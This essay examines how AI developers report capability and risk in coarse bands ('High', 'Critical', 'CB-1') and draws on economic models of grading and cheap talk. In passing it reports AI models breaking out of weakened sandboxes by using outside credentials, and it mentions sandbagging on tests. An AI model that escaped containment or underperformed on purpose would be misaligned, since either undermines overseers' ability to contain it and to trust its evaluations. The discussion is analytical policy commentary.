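# Coarse reporting of AI capability and risk levels, and whether it informs the public

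## How AI developers report capability and risk

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them before release for a short list of abilities that could lead to disaster, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. They often report the results to the public as a single word or code. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, places its models at "High" or "Critical". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that a model has "CB-1" capabilities, or that the risk it poses is "low". A label like "High" or "CB-1" is a band, one of a few ordered categories that stands in for a measured value.

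The labels get their meaning from a safety framework, a policy in which the developer defines its capability thresholds in advance. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published such frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. When a developer releases a new model, it applies the framework and publishes a model report (the companies call it a system card or model card) describing the tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it makes its case for how much danger its models pose together, including models that only its own staff use.

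### From a test score to a band

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives enough detail to trace one result from start to finish. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. One of its tests of the model used 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements about it, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Astra scored 55.78%, while 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and takes as an estimate of the 80th percentile. OpenAI uses that figure as an "indicative threshold", a score that it takes as a sign that the model may have reached the dangerous level.

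There is a choice buried in that number. OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions that could help a weapon-maker, and a refusal is no evidence that the model lacks the answer. So OpenAI publishes a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On the virology test the adjustment changes nothing, since Astra is far above the line either way. Elsewhere it matters, as the four tests that OpenAI uses for the High level in biology show:

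| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on ("tacit") laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI reports that three of the four test scores are above their thresholds. Only two of the raw scores are, because the tacit-knowledge score exceeds its threshold only after the adjustment. OpenAI also suspects that two of these three tests are at or near saturation, meaning that strong models all score about as well as the test allows and the test no longer distinguishes between them. It is considering retiring both tests.

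Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework, staff compile the scores into an internal Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how far to trust the tests, rather than a formula. The panel then recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership approves or rejects. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High, and added that further laboratory studies might change its mind. A reader who sees only the word "High" could easily take this for the stronger claim that Astra can help a beginner make a biological weapon.

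A rating of "High" also doesn't show how far a model is from the next level, Critical. For Critical in biology, OpenAI uses four tests of biological design. Their provisional thresholds draw on a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI admits they are difficult to set. Astra fell short on all four tests. In predicting which variants of a viral shell would assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In predicting which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter, the better of two versions scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. The scales differ, so the gaps are not exactly comparable, but the first score looks close to its threshold and the second looks far from it.

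OpenAI relied more on expert assessment when it rated the same model's cybersecurity capability. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical, making it the first of the company's models to receive that rating. Some of the evidence came from benchmarks, but the strongest came from two exercises in which OpenAI's experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, then supplied no ideas of their own. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some protections, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It produced a working attack on the operating system in less than 12 hours.

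It is unclear whether two products are enough to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, which refers to attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" or, alternatively, novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Irregular, an outside security company that also tested Astra, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The findings may well be compatible, since the targets and the effort put into each test differed. But someone had to weigh them, and a reasonable panel might have stayed at "cannot rule out" for longer.

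### Four coarse forms of disclosure

Developers compress their results in several ways, and each way loses something different.

The least detailed reports state only whether a model reached a threshold, not how far above or below it the model was. For example, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company's internal measures show no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of its own development. That statement would be true whether the speed-up was 10% or 90%. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3 times. METR's figure concerns a later internal model, so it does not contradict what Anthropic wrote about Opus 5.5 in September. Mowshowitz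 objects that Anthropic reached the same verdict for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, when an outside estimate was so close to the threshold.

Two or more thresholds in one area form an ordered band, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. OpenAI describes High as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as capability that could open routes with no precedent. It dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025, saying they played no part in its actual procedures, so a model below High now has no label. Astra is in that position for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. It found and fixed 78.05% of a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI wrote that this result is below the High threshold, but did not give a number for the threshold.

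A verbal risk rating summarizes in a few words the danger that remains after safeguards. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model acting on its own in harmful ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Two people can agree on that phrase while having quite different probabilities in mind.

Last, a disclosure is top-coded when every value above some point is reported the same way. A figure given as "at least" so many hours is top-coded, and so is any highest band with no upper limit. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so a successor to Astra with far greater hacking ability would get the same rating. Test scores can also be top-coded. ExploitBench asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried,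 so no later model can score higher. OpenAI suspected that exposure to old vulnerabilities had inflated the result, and built a new version from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

### Capability bands and risk ratings

A capability band describes what a model can do without its safeguards. A risk rating describes the danger that remains with safeguards in place, given who has access to the model and how it tends to behave. A model can therefore rate high on capability and low on risk. OpenAI put Astra in its highest cybersecurity band and said in the same announcement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Readers who hear only about the band may be more frightened than OpenAI thinks is warranted, while those who hear only the claim about safeguards may not realise how much depends on them working.

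Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong blocks on biology and cybersecurity requests and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser blocks and is available to organisations that apply for access. The underlying capability is the same in both, but the risk depends on which version a given person can reach and whether the blocks work.

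Ratings can also change for reasons other than a model's abilities. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that the company had previously judged the alignment risk of its strongest general-access model, Claude Fable 5, to be very low. (Alignment risk, or misalignment risk, is the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions.) By September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave the rating as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. The new rating therefore reflected lower confidence, and it would be a mistake to read it as a measurement of a more dangerous model.

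The same rating can also be based on different kinds of argument. In that September summary, Anthropic also rates the risk from automated AI research as "low", citing the model's capability, which it says remains well below that of its human researchers. If the model improved enough, that reason would no longer hold, whatever the safeguards. The "low" rating for misalignment depends on other things, including how the model behaves and whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch problems.

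### The schemes in force

The table below paraphrases OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its framework, and the company repeated the cybersecurity wording almost unchanged when it classified Astra. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Developer and band | What the developer means by it | What follows | Recent placement |
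|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), as a precaution |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a threat without people | Halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Astra does not reach it |
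| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened systems without people, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | Halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | GPT-6 Astra |
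| OpenAI, High, AI self-improvement | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant, relative to 2024 | Security controls | Astra does not reach it |
| OpenAI, Critical, AI self-improvement | Fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, kept up for months | Halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Astra does not reach it |
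| Anthropic, CB-1 | Meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in making a known chemical or biological weapon | Expanded biological safeguards on the general-access models | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Functionally replaces the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons | A strong argument that the risk is under control | Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) does not reach it |
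| Anthropic, verbal rating for misalignment | The company's overall judgement of the risk of catastrophic harm | A written argument in the periodic risk report | "Low" for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |

The rule for Critical was less absolute in Astra's case than its wording suggests. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It then judged the safeguards good enough to release the model to the public.

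Anthropic's scheme is deliberately looser. The company used to sort its protections into numbered safety levels. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3.0 of the policy replaced those levels with a duty to make a strong case for safety. He objects that Anthropic both makes the case and decides whether it is good. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research.

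Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Its tests also have an "alert threshold", set lower so that a model reaches it first. Someone reading a Google model report therefore has to check separately whether the model reached each one, because a model that has set off an alert may still be below the critical level. Meta also has a framework, which OpenAI credits as a partial source for its own rules on which capabilities to track.

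Applying these definitions takes judgment, because someone has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help, a "reasonably hardened" target or a "highly dangerous" threat. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, often because its thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only the written frameworks, and companies may act differently in practice. OpenAI does quantify "severe harm", as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But its framework also refers to safeguards that "sufficiently" minimize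 the risk, and its Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether they do.

### A matter of degree

These companies publish more than a label. The Astra report has dozens of charts and gives scores, human comparison groups and, in places, margins of error. It also includes results from outside testers, some of them awkward for OpenAI. It withholds the names of the products that Astra broke into, how the attacks worked, the detailed scenarios for biological misuse, and the full internal report on safeguards, of which the public gets a summary. OpenAI's framework allows it to redact or summarize results where necessary, for reasons that include safety and intellectual property.

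How coarse the reporting is depends largely on the risk. In biology, OpenAI sets scores beside numerical thresholds, so readers can redo the comparison and disagree with it. In cybersecurity, it gives many scores but relies on expert judgement to decide whether they amount to "Critical". For misalignment, the headline is a phrase, and any support for it is in a long argument that few people will read.

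A developer can still inform the public about a risk that has no band. Anthropic's current policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, according to Mowshowitz, but the company publishes many numbers on the subject. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosure meant to keep a program away from the rest of a computer), it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the first Mythos 5. Readers can see a trend in figures like these, but not a level at which Anthropic has promised to act.

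Anthropic's biology results include both a threshold and scores, but it is hard to connect them. For Mythos 5.2, the company had teams use the model on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, though no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold. thezvi agrees but objects that nobody outside the company can tell how high the numbers would have to be to change that conclusion. Publishing more scores would not answer this objection without a rule for interpreting them.

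People who accept all these facts still disagree about what developers should tell the public. Some think a few broad bands are enough if each has a clear definition and a known consequence, because outsiders can then learn what matters without false precision. Others want developers to publish every test's method, score, uncertainty, comparison point and interpretation, leaving out only the hazardous details. Still others would accept a band as the headline if people outside the company have seen and checked the evidence behind it.

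## The case for reporting in a few broad bands

The case for broad bands comes partly from the developers, who have explained some of their reasons for using them, and partly from economists, who have long wondered why organisations that measure quality in detail so often publish only a coarse grade.

### Labels tied to decisions

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the company's April 2025 rules, presents High and Critical as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". To check whether OpenAI is keeping its own rules, readers need to know which commitments apply, and a model's band shows them. To work this out from a virology score of 55.78%, they would also need to know where the threshold is and how far OpenAI's panel trusted the test.

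An earlier version of the policy tied the label even more closely to action. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. A reader could therefore tell from the label whether a release was within the rules.

If a person has three possible actions, and the right one depends only on which of three ranges a value falls in, then knowing the range is worth as much to that person as knowing the exact value, provided the boundaries are in the right places. In *Coarse Information Design*, Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2023) find that a report limited to a fixed number of categories should divide the scale finely where values are most likely to fall and where a well-informed decision is worth most, and use wide categories elsewhere. They take the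 limit on categories as given, because people have limited time, memory and expertise, and don't claim that a coarse report is better than an exact one.

They also point out that people who make different decisions from the same research, such as a head of engineering and a chief executive, need different summaries. OpenAI chose its boundaries to suit its own decisions. A hospital deciding how fast to patch its computers, or a health ministry deciding whether to stockpile vaccines, might want a boundary somewhere between High and Critical, or well above Critical. The bands could be badly placed for them even if OpenAI assigns every model to the correct one.

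OpenAI acts on more detailed information than the reported band. Under its framework, staff will start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has made a formal determination. This is sensible, but it requires knowing how close the model is to the threshold. Outsiders who also need time to prepare can't do the same if they are told only whether the model has crossed it.

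The action attached to a band can also change. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of capability. Its own rules require it to judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other company. A reader who takes "High" to mean a particular set of protections would also have to watch for these announcements.

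### Noisy tests and false precision

Astra fixed 32 of OpenAI's 41 research bugs, for a score of 78.05%. One more or one fewer fix would have moved the score by 2.4 percentage points. Treating the 41 as a random sample of such bugs gives a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 88%. The two decimal places suggest far more precision than a test of this size can have.

Sampling error may be a smaller problem than tests that understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better tools and techniques. It also considers whether a model may be sandbagging, which means doing worse in a test than it would in real use. A defender of bands can reasonably argue that readers given numbers produced under these conditions will be tempted to rank models on meaningless differences, and that "High, as a precaution" is a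 fairer account of what the company knows.

A band contains the same errors as the score it is based on. If a score is close to a boundary, a few lucky answers can move the model up a whole category, and someone who sees only the category can't tell that it was close. False precision is a good objection to bare numbers, but publishing an interval deals with it and keeps the score.

Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, in *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, describe the usual objection to coarse reports as a "free disposal" argument. Anyone who finds precise scores unhelpful can group them into categories, but nobody can recover a score from its category. OpenAI's bands do include the panel's opinion of how far to trust each test, which the scores lack. That is a good reason to publish the bands alongside the scores, but a much weaker reason to publish only the bands.

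The immaturity of the tests may even be a reason to disclose more. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues this for tests of chemical and biological ability. AI evaluation is still a young science, and developers sometimes test under severe time pressure. A wider pool of expert readers could find mistakes and suggest better methods, but only if they can see how the developer ran the test.

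### Hazards and trade secrets

Some details are dangerous to publish. A complete account of how a model helped someone through a difficult step in making a pathogen would help others through the same step. OpenAI notes that much of the necessary knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A developer studying that risk with a government might be able to publish little more than an overall conclusion.

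The developers' fullest joint statement of the argument is Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from March 2025 by an industry body of AI companies. The Forum distinguishes information hazards, where the published facts are themselves useful for causing harm, from attention hazards, where publication alerts people to a possibility that they had overlooked. Reports on biological tests, it warns, "may unwittingly increase the very risks they seek to better understand". It proposes three audiences for the results:

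| Audience | What developers would share with them |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The research question, general methods, the expertise of human participants, scores and human comparison scores, the general level of risk before and after safeguards, and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and techniques used to improve the model's performance |
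| The developer and others responsible for safeguards | Specific ways to exploit a model, training data and private test sets |

The Forum gives both commercial and safety reasons for withholding information. It would restrict some custom-made tests because they are proprietary, and it would keep the specifics of training data private because of "misuse risks, proprietary concerns, and attention hazards". Many experts wanted developers to tell the public how they had improved a model's performance for a test, but there wasn't enough consensus to put this information in the public tier.

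Even so, the public tier includes much more than just a level. The Forum recommends that reports include a sample question, with hazardous details removed, and complete results for any publicly available benchmark. A developer that published only "High" or "not High" would fall well short of its own industry's recommendations.

The Forum says that if a model has crossed a threshold, developers may choose to publish only high-level information, such as the overall risk level. But it adds that some experts want a developer to be more open than usual when it claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to assess that claim and there is less hazardous material to hide. Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 is such a claim, so by this reasoning it would call for more supporting detail than an admission that the model had reached the threshold.

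The Forum's brief covers only biology, and the hazard argument looks weaker in some other fields. OpenAI leaves out the High threshold for its bug-fixing test, for instance, though publishing it seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The reason may be commercial, or OpenAI may not use a fixed figure. OpenAI allows itself to redact results "to protect intellectual property or safety", so readers often can't tell which of those two reasons explains a gap in a report.

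### Coarse grades and the willingness to take part

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) argues that coarse grades can leave the public with more accurate beliefs than exact ones. The paper seeks to explain why certificates such as eco-labels usually show that a product has passed but not its score. Its explanation is that mediocre firms would rather stay uncertified than reveal exactly how mediocre they are, and a simple "pass" can persuade some of them to take part.

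In their simplest example, a firm's product has a quality *q*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The firm knows *q* and the public doesn't. A certifier announces how it will grade, and the firm then decides whether to apply. Applying takes time and trouble, which the firm counts as a loss of *c* on the same scale as quality. If the firm applies, the certifier measures *q* perfectly and publishes the grade. The public estimates the firm's quality as the average for all firms with that grade, or as the average for uncertified firms if the firm has no grade. The firm wants this estimate to be as high as possible, after subtracting *c* if it applies.

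The certifier wants only to inform the public, so it tries to minimise the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the public's estimate and the truth. If the public knows only that *q* lies in a band of width *w*, it guesses the midpoint, and the band adds *w*³/12 to the error. With no grading, there is a single band of width 1, so the error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Exact grading publishes *q* for every firm that applies. The best firms apply and the worst stay away, so a firm of some quality *x* is indifferent between the two. It gets *x* − *c* if it applies. If it stays away, the public knows only that its quality is between 0 and *x*, and estimates it as *x*/2. Setting *x* − *c* equal to *x*/2 gives *x* = 2*c*. The public therefore knows the exact quality of every firm above 2*c*, and only that the others are below 2*c*. The error comes entirely from that lower band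 of width 2*c*, and is (2*c*)³/12 = 2*c*³/3.

Pass-fail grading publishes only whether *q* is above some mark *p*. Firms that pass have an average quality of (1 + *p*)/2, and the rest have an average of *p*/2. The difference is 1/2 wherever the mark is, so every firm good enough to pass will apply as long as *c* is no more than 1/2. The certifier can therefore choose the most informative mark, *p* = 1/2. This creates two bands of width 1/2, each adding 1/96 to the error, for a total of 1/48.

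In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's third scheme, "honors" grading, the certifier publishes exact scores for the best firms (in this example, those above 2*c*), gives a "pass" to a middle group (those between *c* and 2*c*), and leaves the rest uncertified. The public estimates a passing firm's quality at 3*c*/2 and an uncertified firm's at *c*/2. The difference is *c*, just enough to cover the cost of applying. Honors grading splits the single band of width 2*c* under exact grading into two bands of width *c*, so the error falls to 2 × *c*³/12 = *c*³/6, a quarter of what it was. The public still learns the exact quality of every firm above 2*c*, as it did under exact grading.

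How these schemes compare depends heavily on the cost:

| Scheme | Error in general | Error at *c* = 0.1 | Share certified at *c* = 0.1 | Error at *c* = 0.4 | Share certified at *c* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2*c*³/3 | 0.0007 | 80% | 0.0427 | 20% |
| Pass-fail | 1/48 | 0.0208 | 50% | 0.0208 | 50% |
| Honors | *c*³/6 | 0.0002 | 90% | 0.0107 | 60% |

When applying costs little, pass-fail grading informs people much less well than exact grading. At *c* = 0.1 its error is about 31 times as large, because most firms would accept an exact score at that cost. At *c* = 0.4, exact grading attracts only a fifth of firms and has about twice the error of pass-fail. The two errors are equal when 2*c*³/3 = 1/48, or *c* is about 0.315. Pass-fail is therefore more informative only if applying costs a firm at least nearly a third of the difference in value between the worst possible product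 and the best. In this example, honors grading beats both at any cost below 1/2.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, under their assumptions, some coarseness is always best, even when quality isn't evenly spread, and that the best scheme is either pass-fail or honors. If low-quality firms are the most common, pass-fail can beat honors once costs are high enough. If high-quality firms are the most common, then at some costs no firm would apply for an exact grade but many would apply for a pass. As the cost approaches zero, though, the best scheme publishes nearly every firm's exact score.

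Schemes with several bands, like OpenAI's, need a further justification. Harbaugh and Rasmusen find one when the public already expects some firms to be much better than others. A firm with a poor reputation may find a "Silver" rating worth having, while a firm with a good reputation may apply only if it can get "Gold". This might be why the LEED scheme for green buildings has four levels. It can't explain OpenAI's levels, because OpenAI uses them to rate its own models, but something similar could apply elsewhere in AI, since readers expect more of a leading company than of a small newcomer.

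The paper also compares its theory with real labels. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels from OECD countries for which data could be found, only 5 gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives figures for energy use and expected cost.

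That is what the theory predicts, although five mandatory labels is a very small sample and the pattern could have other explanations. One is that coarse grades are easier to read, but Harbaugh and Rasmusen doubt this because people use the detailed scores that review websites publish, and because the US Federal Trade Commission found in its own tests that consumers learned most from exact energy costs. Another is that certifiers want to flatter the firms they certify, but this probably isn't the whole explanation either, since nonprofits ran 209 of the 363 environmental labelling schemes in one directory and industry groups ran only 59.

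### From eco-labels to AI models

The argument depends on an honest outside certifier that has to persuade firms to have their models tested. But OpenAI and Anthropic grade their own models. When OpenAI's panel decides that Astra is High, it already has the scores, so nobody needs to be persuaded to take part. Withholding the scores at that point leaves the public less informed without increasing participation.

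A defender could reply that broad bands encourage companies to take part in reporting at all. The twelve companies that published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit did so voluntarily, and some might have refused if they had been required to publish full results for every model. This is plausible, but it is a guess. The same companies also publish many scores voluntarily, which suggests that publishing is often a small burden for them. When the burden is small, something close to full reporting is best in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's own model.

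The example assumes that a firm pays the same *c* however fine the grade is. It leaves out the harm to a developer if an exact result would reveal hazardous details or a trade secret and a band would not. In that case, the argument for a band is stronger than the formulas above suggest. How much stronger depends on what the result reveals. A multiple-choice score reveals very little compared with the steps of a successful cyberattack.

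The theory fits outside testers better than it fits developers. A camera maker can't stop a reviewer from buying its camera, so reviewers publish detailed ratings, as Harbaugh and Rasmusen would expect. Someone testing an ordinary released AI model is in a similar position. But tests for dangerous abilities often need access before release, or a special version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and only the developer can provide these. A tester known for publishing embarrassing figures may find it harder to get either one. Promising to publish only a broad verdict could therefore lead to more testing and a better-informed public.

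The argument is also weaker where reporting is mandatory, because a company that has to report needs no encouragement to take part. Disclosure laws now require some reporting from the largest AI developers. Harbaugh and Rasmusen state that where a label is mandatory, moving away from exact grades would hurt consumers.

They also assume that the certifier measures quality perfectly, which no AI test does. Noise makes an exact score less valuable and a pass mark less reliable, so it doesn't obviously favour bands. A more serious difference is that their certifier commits to a grading scheme in advance and sticks to it, while a developer that relies on holistic judgment has more room to decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

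Honors grading does not support the mixture of exact scores and open-ended bands found in AI reports if quality means safety. It would then publish exact figures for the safest models, give a "pass" to a middle group, and leave the most dangerous ones uncertified. Top-coded disclosure also puts the most dangerous models in one undivided group. But in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's example, the uncertified group exists only because those firms refuse to be measured, and the certifier would publish their scores if it had them. A developer that puts every model above some point into "Critical" may well have measured the differences between them.

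AI companies also like to advertise capability. If quality means capability, honors grading would give exact scores to the most capable models, which are the ones that top-coding groups together.

Mean squared error is also a poor measure here because it counts a mistake of a given size as equally bad anywhere on the scale. Mistaking a model that can break into a few well-defended systems for one that can break into most of them could be disastrous, whereas an error of the same size among nearly harmless models would matter very little. Lyu and colleagues' rule, to divide the scale finely where good decisions matter most, would put extra boundaries at the dangerous end, but OpenAI's scheme has none above Critical.

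### Coarseness from a conflict of interest

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) offers an older and less flattering explanation for coarse reports. It analyses what economists now call cheap talk, in which one person knows something and sends a message to another, who then makes a decision that affects both of them. The message affects them only through that decision, and the receiver can't check it. The two want somewhat different decisions. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium the sender reports, in effect, only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, later corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem itself was right.

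A small example shows why exact reports fail. Suppose the danger from an AI model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the public wants its precautions to match the true figure. The developer wants the public to act as though the danger were 0.1 lower than it is. If the public believed exact figures, a developer whose model was at 0.7 would report 0.6. The public would learn to add 0.1 to every report, developers would subtract more in response, and the figures would become uninformative.

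Developers can still have reason to report truthfully with two bands, where "low" means anything below 0.7 and "high" means anything above it. The public prepares for the average of the reported band, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A developer at 0.8 would like the public to prepare for 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully reports "high". A developer at 0.5 would like 0.4, which is closer to 0.35, so it truthfully reports "low". The boundary has to be at 0.7 because a developer there would like 0.6, which is halfway between 0.35 and 0.85, so it has no reason to prefer either report.

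In general, if the developer wants the public to act as though the danger were lower by *b*, the boundary has to be at 1/2 + 2*b*. As the conflict of interest grows, "low" covers more of the scale. Once *b* reaches 1/4, "low" covers the whole scale and the label gives the public no information. A third band is possible only if *b* is below 1/12. Uneven bands are also less informative than even ones. With the boundary at 0.7, the mean squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.021 for a pass-fail scheme split at the midpoint.

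This gives some support to reporting in bands. If nobody can check a developer's claims, demanding more exact figures won't produce more truth, and a rough but honest label may be the best available. But on this theory, bands are needed only because the public can't trust the developer. Anything that brings the two sides' interests closer, or lets the public check the figures, makes a finer report possible. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, the certifier uses coarse grades even though everyone trusts it, so the two theories imply different remedies for the same vague label.

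Goel and Thakor (2015), in *Information reliability and welfare*, apply the cheap-talk idea to credit ratings. Default risk is continuous, but rating agencies sort borrowers into only a couple of dozen grades. In Goel and Thakor's model, an agency cares about both the companies that issue debt and the investors who buy it. It would like to inflate ratings a little, but would rather give an unbiased rating than inflate one beyond a certain limit. On a fine scale, moving a borrower up one grade is a small exaggeration, so the agency would be tempted to do it. With only a few grades, the same move is a large exaggeration, so the agency rates honestly, though the lost detail can make investment less efficient.

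A developer that rates its own model has a more direct interest in the result than a credit rating agency does. A lower risk rating could make a release easier to defend, while a high capability band might impress customers. Because these motives conflict, the theory doesn't predict the direction in which a particular label will be biased. Goel and Thakor also find that competition between agencies can make ratings coarser still, so rivalry between AI companies may not produce fuller reports.

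Other economists disagree about the effect of competition and about whether coarse ratings do harm. In the model of Biswas and colleagues, a shared grade for good and middling companies lets the middling ones borrow more cheaply, which in some cases gives them a reason to reduce their risk of default. In those cases, with precise ratings, they wouldn't make the effort and wouldn't get a loan. Competition can also make ratings more precise in this model.

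For the same to happen in AI, a shared label such as "adequately safe" would have to bring weaker developers enough business that they chose to spend more on safety. This is possible, but depending on the numbers used in the model, the middling companies may instead take the cheap loans and make no effort. Nobody has shown which case resembles the AI industry.

Who pays for a rating can also affect its precision. In *Seller paid Ratings* (2022), secret payments from the seller to the rater tend to be larger for high ratings, which leads to coarse ratings, while public payments allow precise ones. AI developers sometimes hire the companies that test their models, so publishing the terms of those contracts might improve the precision of the results as much as a rule about how to report them.

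None of these theories exactly describes a developer that publishes a band along with some of its evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with theories in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Those theories probably better fit a large company whose false statements could bring lawsuits or be exposed by outside tests. In them, a developer whose model is far below a threshold has good reason to say so. If it says only that the model is below the threshold, a sceptical reader will suspect that the model is close to it.

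That suspicion should be weaker when the cost of saying more is higher. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's formula for exact grading gives a rough guide. Firms stay silent only if their quality is below 2*c*, where *c* is the cost of publishing. If *c* is 0.1, silence puts a firm in the worst fifth, but if *c* is 0.4, four-fifths of firms stay silent and their silence reveals little about their quality. A developer that withholds a hazardous laboratory protocol can point to the danger of publishing it. One that withholds the threshold score for a bug-fixing test has to explain its reason, or readers may assume the worst.

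## The case for publishing full evaluation results

Suppose a company announces that its new model is below its threshold for biological weapons. The announcement may be correct, but the company could have reached the same verdict by using a test that was too easy, testing the model carelessly, or misreading sound results. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if they can see how the company tested the model and what it found. Without that information, they also can't tell whether two companies with the same verdict did comparable work, and other developers can't learn from any mistakes the company made.

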